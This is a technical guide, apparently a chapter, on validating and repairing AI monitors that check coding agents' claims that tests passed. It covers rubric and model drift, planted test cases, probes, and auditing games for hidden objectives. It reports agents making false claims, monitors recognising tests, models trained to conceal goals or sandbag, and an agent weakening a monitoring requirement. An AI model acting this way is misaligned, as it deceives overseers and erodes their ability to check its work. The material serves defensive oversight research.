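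Some airport screeners reported that they had spotted planted images because they looked artificial. To measure the effect of such flaws, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 83 screeners a simulated shift with images from a real airport. About one planted image in six had visible faults, although Buser and colleagues put the share at a third. Screeners found threats more easily when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. Excluding the badly aligned images would have raised the airport's miss rate on planted threats from 11.7% to 12.8%.

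That is a small distortion, but an AI monitor might recognise many more of its planted cases. Suppose it misses half of the real confident false claims and catches every planted one that it recognises. With 20 planted cases and an alarm at four misses, the test holds up until recognition is common:

| Share of planted cases the monitor recognises | Apparent miss rate | Chance of an alarm in one week |
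|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.9% |
| Half | 25% | 77% |
| Four in five | 10% | 13% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Recognizing a test could also make a monitor look worse than it is. The monitor might pass a planted violation because it classified the session as a harmless exercise, and the team would then get a false alarm about a monitor that handles real sessions well.

The team can estimate how recognisable its planted cases are by mixing them with real sessions and asking people, and the model behind the monitor, to pick them out. A result no better than chance is reassuring but not conclusive, because a trace of editing can affect a verdict even if the model can't point to it when asked. Compliant sessions edited in the same way carry the same traces, so they can help reveal a monitor that flags the traces instead of the violation. They don't expose a monitor that recognises a test and then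 reads the log more carefully, since it would judge both kinds of session correctly.

For that problem, the best cases are ones that nobody edited. The team can reuse real cases in which an audit confirmed that a claim was false, or run the agent in a copy of the environment until it makes a false claim of its own. Riz à Porta and colleagues found faults in about 7% of the threats projected into bags but in 45% of those projected onto loose items in a tray, so they advise using moderately cluttered bags. By analogy, an edit may show less in a long, untidy coding session than in a short one, although nobody seems to have tested this with monitors.

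If the monitor recognises a steady share of planted cases as tests, the harm is limited because the weekly rule and the running total measure change. For example, if it has always recognised a quarter of them, a rise in misses among the rest will still show up. Comparing results over time becomes unreliable when the team switches to a new model that is better at recognising tests, since the miss rate on planted cases could then fall while the miss rate on real ones rises. The team can check for this using confirmed violations from ordinary traffic. There will be few of them, but if the monitor catches 19 of 20 planted cases and only two of the six real ones found by an audit, the planted cases are probably too easy to recognise.

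## Changing the rubric, the model or the rules without losing the check

A monitor used for months will change. Someone may reword the rubric to cut false alarms, a supplier may retire the model, or an engineer may delete a rule that seems to do nothing. Any of these changes can move the monitor away from its assigned criterion while its validation score, usually its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled cases, stays level or rises.

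### Rubric edits that pass validation

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, call one form of this "rubric-induced preference drift". They studied judges that choose the better of two answers. A team checks its rubric on a benchmark, a set of comparisons with known human preferences, then uses it on other material (the target) where nobody checks the verdicts. Replacing rubric R with R′ causes drift if two conditions hold:

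target agreement under R′ < target agreement under R − τ

benchmark agreement under R′ ≥ benchmark agreement under R − ε

Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the judge matches the human preference. τ is the smallest loss that counts as drift, and ε is the small loss the team would tolerate on the benchmark. The model and the answers stay the same, so any change comes from the rubric's wording.

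In the worst case for judging helpfulness, Qwen3-14B's agreement on the target fell from 61.9% to 52.4%, while its benchmark score rose slightly. In the worst case for judging harmlessness, agreement fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, while the benchmark score rose two points. Reading the new rubrics probably would not have revealed the problem, since both people and language models tended to prefer them to the originals in blind comparisons.

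These edits came from a search aimed at producing drift, so they show that such losses are possible but not that they are typical. *When Rubrics Backfire*, another version of the work, presents the drift as a risk of natural-looking refinements. For comparison, Ding and colleagues refined rubrics for the benchmark alone, which is a better guide to ordinary editing. Across three judge models and four pairs of datasets, agreement on the target fell in seven of 12 cases, by at most 4.7 points, and rose in four, once by 8.1 points. The benchmark score rose by between one and two points in both the case with the largest fall and the case with the largest rise, so the gain didn't show whether agreement on the target had improved or worsened.

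Developers also use judges' verdicts to train other models. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on verdicts from a judge with a drifted rubric and another on verdicts made with the original rubric. On target data, a separate judge preferred the drifted-rubric copy's answers in only 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. On benchmark data, the figures were 43.1% and 33.7%, even when that copy had trained only on benchmark comparisons. The judge with the drifted rubric had kept its accuracy on the benchmark, but its verdicts had changed enough to affect what the model learned.

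Three common remedies removed only part of the drift. This is how many percentage points of target agreement were still missing after each:

| Judging task | No remedy | Examples of correct verdicts in the prompt | Majority vote of three judges | A second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first pair of datasets | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, second pair | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
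| Harmlessness, first pair | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, second pair | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Adding a second benchmark worked best overall but made no difference in the worst case, where the drifted rubric passed both benchmarks. More validation data helps only if it includes the kind of case on which the verdicts have changed.

### Rubrics that a model revises

Teams often ask a language model to review a rubric for gaps and vague wording. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. Their judges answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions and passed a report only if every answer was yes. The reports described security problems in made-up computer systems, so the researchers knew which reports were flawed.

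When the reviewing model revised a hand-written checklist, it added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing each problem. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Another checklist, learned from labelled reports, included a question about whether a report mentioned every other real weakness. The reviewing model deleted that question as "vague", and the catch rate for unanticipated omissions fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

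A team can fail to notice that a checklist has become far too strict if most of the test cases are violations. One of the checklists passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy would be 89%. The team can see the problem if it reports the catch rate separately from the pass rate on compliant cases.

To measure how much each question contributes to catching flawed reports, Asgari and colleagues divide the credit for each catch equally among the questions that fail the report. If k questions fail it, each receives 1/k. This is the Shapley value, a standard way to share out a joint result. If the questions were added in random order and the first to fail the report got all the credit, each of the k questions would be equally likely to come first, so each would get 1/k on average. A question has a unique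 catch when it is the only one to fail a flawed report, so deleting it would let the report through.

Suppose the test-claim rubric asks whether the log shows a passing run after the last edit, and whether the closing message is specific. On a normal week's 100 violations, the results would be:

| Question | Violations it fails | Credit | Unique catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a passing run after the last edit? | 100 | 80 × ½ + 20 = 60 | 20 |
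| Is the closing message specific? | 80 | 80 × ½ = 40 | 0 |

Deleting the question about the log would lose 20 catches. But if the team had only ten labelled violations, chosen at random, there would be an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none had a confident message. The log question would then catch nothing that the other questions missed, so deleting it would look harmless.

The reviewing models deleted 186 questions in the experiments. Of these, 78 had caught a problem that no other question caught, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct report. Asgari and colleagues tried several rules for accepting or rejecting a revision. The best one combined the credit calculation with a ban on deleting questions learned from human labels, and it kept nine of ten drifting series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. The judges and reviewers were all Claude models and most of the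 systems were synthetic, although the drift also appeared in two human-labeled text collections.

### When people change the criterion

People revise their standards as they work, too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". It describes nine practitioners building checks for a model that picked out names in tweets. Two of them began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns. Participants also discovered some of their requirements only by grading, so they couldn't have written a complete rubric in advance.

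A change like this can be an improvement. The test-claim team might notice that agents often correct a comment after the last test run, and decide that such an edit shouldn't count. That changes the criterion, so the team needs to relabel every test case it affects. The team should also record its reason so someone else can judge whether it has corrected a mistake or just got used to what the agents do.

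Rewriting the rubric doesn't guarantee that the verdicts will change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubrics for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving Llama. A small model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty. Even so, a team that tightens a rubric should test whether the verdicts have changed.

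### Replacing the model

A newer model isn't necessarily a better monitor. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges along two upgrade paths: Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7. In 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, they found a reliable gain only between the two smallest Qwen3 models, on two of three sets of paired answers, after correcting for the number of tests. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points on those sets. Stronger judges were less biased, but M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

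Accuracy also can't tell a team what kind of change has taken place. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z is a list of the judge's assessments of separate qualities, w is the weight it gives each one, b is an overall offset, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version can change the offset, the weights or the conversion, and each change needs a different response:

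| What changed | Sign in a test on fixed cases | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The offset, so all scores move together | More than 10% of cases cross the cutoff, but their order holds | Recalibrate the scores |
| The weights, so cases change order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's own repeated rankings | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| The conversion, so scores stop distinguishing cases | More than half the cases get the same score, or good and flawed cases score less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new version |

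A monitor that has switched from the criterion to a proxy belongs in the middle row. Recalibration can't fix this, because two sessions that used to get the same score may now get different ones.

Zhang and Yang tested upgrades in three model families by having old and new versions score research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Rewording the prompt restored some variation. This version didn't have the problem when it judged code, so a team that tested it only on code would have missed the fault.

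Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a small set of fixed cases are enough to identify the kind of change. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the test then gave the matching diagnosis for two more upgrades. It was less reliable at measuring the size of a change. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the fixed cases and 0.11 on a larger pool, while the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the fixed cases and 0.73 on the pool.

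### Rules that never fire

Small decisions across an organisation can weaken a monitor even when nobody sets out to change it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, uses a method for finding how a system could fail through ordinary variation while every part works as designed. In one pattern it describes, teams trim rules that never fire while exceptions to permissions pile up and the amount of code to review outgrows the review requirements. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the same pressures, such as productivity and too many alerts, drive all of them, so several safeguards weaken at once.

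Carlucci and colleagues also found that public safety frameworks name the controls that enforce policies but not who keeps those policies up to date. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may miss the combined effect of several changes. The researchers have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice, and suggest that companies track figures such as the number and age of exceptions. Agents may also loosen requirements. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one agent had weakened a monitoring requirement when it handed work to another, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

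A rule that has never fired may still be working. Suppose it covers a violation that occurs once in 100,000 sessions on average. Over 13 weeks the monitor reads 130,000 sessions, and the chance that no such violation occurs is

e^(−1.3) ≈ 0.27

Even a perfect rule would therefore have more than a one-in-four chance of flagging nothing for a whole quarter. Before deleting the rule, the team can plant a few violations that it should catch. If it catches them, the lack of flags only shows that the violation is rare, and the team can decide whether the violation is serious enough to keep running the rule.

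### Comparing the old version with the new

An anchor set is a fixed collection of cases with known answers that the team reruns after every change to the monitor. It needs many disagreement cases, and a random sample of ordinary traffic would contain too few. For the test-claim monitor, a better set has 100 sessions for each combination of true or false claim and confident or vague message.

A revision could then go through these steps:

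1. Write down what is changing, why, and which verdicts should change as a result. If possible, change one thing at a time.
2. Run the current version on the anchor set twice, to see how often it disagrees with itself.
3. Run the new version on the same cases and count the changes in each direction, both overall and for each kind of case.
4. Read every case whose verdict changed.
5. Run both versions side by side on real sessions for a week or two, acting only on the old version's flags.
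6. Enter the results and the decision in a change log, and keep the old version so that the team can go back to it.

The team should compare the new version with both the first approved version and the latest one. If each revision is allowed to lose one point against the previous version, ten revisions could lose ten points and still pass every comparison.

Suppose the team rewrites the rubric to reduce false alarms. The old and new versions give different verdicts on 14 of the 400 anchor cases, so they agree on 96.5%. That sounds reassuring, but 12 of the 14 went from flag to pass and only two went the other way. An exact McNemar test shows whether such an imbalance could easily be chance. It ignores the 386 cases on which the versions agree. If the revision had no overall tendency, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of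 a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

p = 2 × [C(14, 0) + C(14, 1) + C(14, 2)] ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The new version therefore very probably flags less than the old one. The test can't show whether this is an improvement, which depends on which cases changed:

| Anchor cases (100 of each kind) | Flag to pass | Pass to flag | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
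| False claim, confident message | 10 | 0 | 95 | 85 |
| False claim, vague message | 0 | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| True claim, confident message | 2 | 0 | 96 | 98 |
| True claim, vague message | 0 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| All | 12 | 2 | 384 | 378 |

Every changed verdict brought the monitor closer to the proxy. Sessions with confident messages passed more often, and sessions with vague messages were flagged more often. Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94.5%. Ten verdicts became wrong and four became right, a split for which the same test gives p ≈ 0.18, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have found no clear change. Among the confident false claims, all ten changed verdicts became wrong (p ≈ 0.002), which remains convincing after correcting for four separate tests.

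In ordinary use, this revision would look like a success. If the rates in the table held for a normal week of 10,000 sessions, false alarms would drop from 396 to 198 and accuracy would rise from 96% to 98%. The monitor would still catch about 95 of the 100 violations, because better results on the vague messages would nearly offset two more misses among the confident ones.

Running the versions side by side might not expose the problem either. About 200 sessions would go from flag to pass, and only two of them would be new misses. A reviewer who read 20 of the 200 would have an 81% chance of seeing only improvements. Running the versions side by side works better when the old version is accurate and the new one has switched completely to the proxy. If the old version applied the criterion perfectly, the two would differ only on the 20 cases where the criterion and the proxy disagree, and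 a reviewer could read them all in a week.

McNemar's test can miss a change in the rule the monitor is using. If seven verdicts went from flag to pass and seven from pass to flag, p would be 1, so the team should read the changed cases whatever the result.

### Changes that nobody announced

A company that rents its monitor's model from a supplier may not know when the model changes. If the monitor then raises fewer alerts, either the agents or the monitor could have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by rerunning human-labelled anchor cases throughout normal use. Changes in the agents can't affect these fixed cases, so if their scores shift, the monitor must have changed.

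Testing again after every new result creates many false alarms. Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level on simulated streams of scores in which nothing changed, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 and, before each rerun of an anchor case, bets part of it that the judge has become more lenient. In a parallel series, the team bets that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the expected value of each stake stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds however often the team checks the stakes.

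Detecting small changes requires many anchor cases. One real model update moved average scores by no more than about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchor cases and one rerun for every 20 ordinary items, Li detected the update in 7% of runs. With 200 anchor cases and one rerun for every five items, Li detected it in 100% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other.

After an upgrade to the coding agent, the monitor may still be fitted to the previous one, as Carlucci and colleagues warn. Results on the anchor set can stay stable even so, because the old cases contain nothing that only the new agent does. When the agent changes, the team should add labelled sessions from the new agent and keep the old cases to compare the monitor with its earlier versions.

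## Inspecting the inside of a monitor and repairing it

Two monitors can give the same verdict on every case a team has, even though one applies the criterion and the other a proxy. Behavioural tests can't distinguish them until someone finds or makes a disagreement case. Looking inside the monitors might reveal the difference without one, because the two must reach their verdicts differently. Inspection could also suggest which disagreement cases to make.

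Engineers rarely need to inspect the inside of the test-claim monitor, since they can test it with a confident false claim that takes a few minutes to write. Inspection is more useful when nobody has thought of the proxy, or when people can't label the cases that would reveal it.

### Reading a monitor's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from those numbers and leaves the model unchanged. A team could train one to predict whether a log contains a passing run after the last edit. If the probe is accurate but the monitor's verdicts are wrong, the monitor has probably extracted the fact but isn't using it to reach its verdicts.

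Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can decode some information from a judge's activations, that changing the activations can change the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two claims but not the third.

Researchers tested 50 AI judges on LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations matched them 84.6% of the time. But a rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this set, so a probe could do well without any information about quality. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled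 labels. The judges held some useful information that their verdicts did not reflect, though less than the 84.6% score suggests.

Probes had no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time by a rubric. Scoring single answers is closer to a monitor's work, although a monitor that reacts to vague messages does have a surface feature, vagueness, that can mislead it.

Researchers can test whether something in the activations affects the verdict by changing it while the model runs. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In three open models, each kind of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to a clean answer's activations reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from a cued answer's activations brought the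 score back close to the original. A random shift of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The researchers conclude that shifting activations in this direction can control the score, but they do not conclude that this is how cues normally affect it.

Finding a cue in the activations is weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues could detect a cue's presence this way with an AUC of about 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5. Predicting whether the cue had lowered the score was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Even a sound test-claim monitor may represent the tone of the closing message, because it has to read the message to find the claim.

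### Tracing the input and searching the training data

Attribution methods highlight the parts of an input that seem to have driven the output. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested them on image models they had trained to rely on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They also tested methods that measure reliance on a named concept and methods that rank training examples by influence. None reliably revealed a shortcut that the user didn't already suspect, and attribution sometimes pointed to one that the model wasn't using. In a study with 200 people, none of the methods helped participants who hadn't been told what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective.

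An operator who can rerun a monitor can test it more directly by editing the input and seeing whether the verdict changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this for language models in general in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and collects new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

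Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools for reading activations could help an AI predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. None improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions named the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers didn't let the tools change anything inside the model, because the predictor could then have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. For a team that can edit a session and rerun its monitor, these results give little reason to read the activations first.

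A team can also search the training data for possible proxies. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and write each one as a short program. They keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another model then edits each pattern out of some examples while preserving the meaning, and they check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

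This process found ten patterns on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model, on six. One pattern that strongly predicted the label affected neither model, so a correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a monitor has learned it. The search misses anything that a short program can't express. It could find that violations often contain the words "looking good", but not that they are vague, because vagueness can be worded in many ways. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) searched for patterns in judges' preferences, confirming known biases and finding new ones.

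### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Researchers have tested some of these tools in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained a model to pursue high reward in unintended ways and to conceal that objective. Four human teams looked for the objective without knowing it beforehand, and three found it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned not to disclose as an assistant. In another game, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

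People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

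The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's side | 53.2% |
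| A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A tool could also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool picked up activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. More capable investigators may do better, although ten guesses is already generous.

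A monitor that applies a proxy poses a similar problem because its ordinary behaviour looks fine and the auditor has to guess its rule from many possibilities. But the auditor knows what the monitor is supposed to check and can therefore construct cases with known answers. The monitor also has not been trained to conceal its rule, so methods for extracting a confession are less useful, and it may be unable to describe the rule.

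The hidden behaviours in these games come from narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model, whereas a proxy usually comes from the monitor's main training. Karvonen and colleagues' negative result with naturally occurring behaviour is therefore more relevant to monitors than the success rates in AuditBench. So the 58% doesn't estimate how often an auditor would find a proxy.

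### Who checks the checker

Probes and auditing models are checkers too, so they can also learn a proxy. Suppose a team trains a probe to detect a missing test run, using 100 ordinary violations and 100 compliant sessions. A probe that had learned only the tone of the closing message would score 90%, but it would do no better than chance on sessions where every closing message is confident. The team therefore has to test the probe on matched pairs, just as it would test the monitor.

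A more powerful checker can make this worse. Xu and colleagues compared a simple predictor of biased scores with a more complex one. The complex predictor did better on familiar material (AUC 0.93 against 0.85) but worse on unfamiliar benchmarks (0.75 against 0.82). It had picked up features that were useful only in the original material.

One response to this regress is to use independent methods. If two methods each miss 40% of proxies and their failures are unrelated, together they will miss only 16%. But if the same hurried reviewers labelled the data for both, the methods could share most of their failures, and the combined figure could be close to 40%. Methods can also disagree. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the internal components of 41 judges by a common attribution method and by the effect of disabling each component, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31. Evidence from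 disabling components deserves more trust because it comes from an actual change in the verdict.

For some criteria, a mechanical check can end the regress of monitors checking monitors. For example, a person can read a program that compares the times of the last edit and the last passing run, and can test it on logs where the answer is obvious. This only works for criteria that a program can check.

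The team can also test the auditor by training some copies of the monitor to use a proxy and others to use the criterion, then seeing whether the auditor can tell which is which. The test needs the sound copies because an auditor may fail to recognize when nothing is wrong. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined answers from a model with no implanted quirk. It correctly reported that there was none in only 49% of attempts under one prompt and 53% under another.

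A false-alarm rate that high makes an audit almost worthless. Suppose 20 of 100 monitors have adopted a proxy, and an auditor reports a proxy in 58% of those and in 50% of the sound monitors. About 12 of its reports would be correct and 40 would be false, so only 22% would be right, compared with 20% if the team picked monitors at random. The two rates come from different auditors, so this calculation only illustrates why a success rate isn't enough by itself.

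A good result on a known-answer test covers only the proxies that the team thought to train in, and those may be easier to find than proxies that arise naturally.

### Finding the cause and the missed violations

Once a team has confirmed substitution, it can go back to the last version that handles disagreement cases correctly while it looks for the cause. A few reruns of the failed sessions will usually narrow this down:

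| Result on the failed sessions | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| A person can't settle them from the monitor's input | Missing evidence | Restore or add the evidence |
| The same version gets them right in a fresh context | The long run | Start each session in a new context |
| An earlier version gets them right | A revision | Undo the revision |
| Every version gets them wrong, with enough evidence | Training or the original rubric | Spell out the check, add a fixed rule or retrain |

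If an old version no longer reproduces its own recorded verdicts, the supplier may have changed the model without notice.

The team next needs to estimate how many violations the monitor has missed since it last passed a test. Suppose the team plants 20 confident false claims every four weeks, and the monitor passed last time but failed this time. If it switched to the proxy immediately after the last test, it has missed 20 violations a week, or 80 in total. If it switched halfway through, it has missed a little over 40, because even a sound monitor misses a few.

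The problem may also have started before the last passed test. With an alarm at four misses, a monitor that misses 20% of the planted cases still passes a test 41% of the time, and passes two in a row 17% of the time. After a gradual decline, the team should therefore also re-review some sessions from before the last passed test.

The proxy monitor passed 39,680 sessions over the four weeks, and reviewers reading 50 a week would need about 15 years to get through them. A program can narrow these to the sessions with no passing test run after the last edit, so that reviewers only have to check whether the closing message claims that the tests passed. Without such a program, the team could run a sound earlier version of the monitor on all the sessions. If that version catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant sessions, it will find 76 of the 80 violations along with 792 false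 alarms. Reading those 868 sessions would take about 17 weeks, so the team should start with the ones whose code is already in use.

### What fixed rules did in production

The repair should start by giving the monitor any evidence it lacks, because training can't make up for missing evidence. The team should then see whether a program can do part of the check, since simple lookups have sometimes outperformed judges given the same record.

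*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of fixed rules in production. Wahi ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts, and a third model graded each change. Programs checked every proposed change before it reached the grader. They limited the number of edits and examples, looked for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirmed that the new instructions would still produce output in the right format. The grader couldn't approve a change that a program had rejected.

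Over about 50 rounds of changes, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Performance fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The system passed a case that no honest system could pass | 1 |

The grader approved all six changes that later reduced performance, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Measuring the results therefore caught more bad changes than any single rule about their text.

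Wahi overstates the record by describing each of the 13 as a bad change prevented. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the programs enforced a stricter limit than the one the models had been given. The placeholder had also got through at first, because of a fixed rule for handling errors. Without a rubric, the judge's output became unreadable, and the rule replaced every missing score with a 3, which happened to be closer to the human average. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken instructions and kept them until a person noticed. Wahi also had no comparison group without the rules, so the count can't be used to measure how much the rules improved the final results.

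The test-claim team could apply the same principle by having a program check the log and the model read only the closing message. If the message claims that the tests passed but the program finds no pass in the log, the session gets a flag that no model can overrule. The model could still misread the message, but checking the log would no longer depend on the model. The program could fail on an unfamiliar test command, so it needs to be tested with matched pairs too.

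Rewriting the rubric was less successful for Wahi. Four rounds of changes to a judge of code quality lowered its agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking the judge for its reasons before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%. That gain amounts to only five of the 54 code directories and comes from a single run, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

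### Why retraining may teach a narrower proxy

The team already has the failed sessions, with correct labels, but retraining on them could teach the monitor a shortcut. If all 20 contain a message like "All 36 tests pass", the monitor could learn to flag vague messages and any message that gives a number of tests. It would then catch all 20 without reading the log.

Earlier training on long transcripts mostly helped with violations like those in the training set, and Wahi's code judge shows the same risk. After it was tuned on 15 directories, the judge agreed with the reference scores on 80% of those 15 but on 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. The labels may explain some of that gap, since people scored the 15 and a model scored the rest.

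Retraining can also teach something other than the check. Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human labels. The share of its answers in the required format rose from 0.3% to 100%, but its overall accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety comparisons and rose by 2.5 points on everything else. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard procedure without adjusting it, so more careful retraining might have avoided the loss.

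A repair can also trade one kind of error for another. Ravuru and Srivastava compared correcting single words with correcting their own patterns in a classifier of toxic comments. With their patterns, one repair method made fewer mistakes on harmless comments that mentioned any of eight social groups, but it missed more of the toxic comments about each group.

To test for a narrower proxy, the team should sort the failed sessions into kinds before retraining and keep at least one kind out of the training data entirely. It could train on confident messages that give a number of tests, for example, and hold back those that say "everything is green". Each violation in the training set also needs a compliant partner with the same closing message. The results on new sessions might look like this:

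| New sessions | Flagged if the monitor learned the check | Flagged if it learned to react to numbers |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, gives a number of tests | 95% | 95% |
| False claim, "everything is green" | 95% | 5% |
| True claim, gives a number of tests | 2% | 90% |

Only the last two rows can expose the new proxy, so a team that retests only the kind of session that failed before will conclude that the repair worked. With gaps this large, 20 sessions in each row are plenty. Someone who hasn't seen the training examples should write the test sessions, or the training and test sets may share a cue that nobody noticed.

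The team should also rerun the anchor set to check that the monitor still gets its earlier cases right. To detect leaked answers, Wahi suggests including a case whose recorded answer no honest analysis would produce. If the retrained monitor gives that answer, it has probably seen the answer key, and the team can't trust its other scores on the set.
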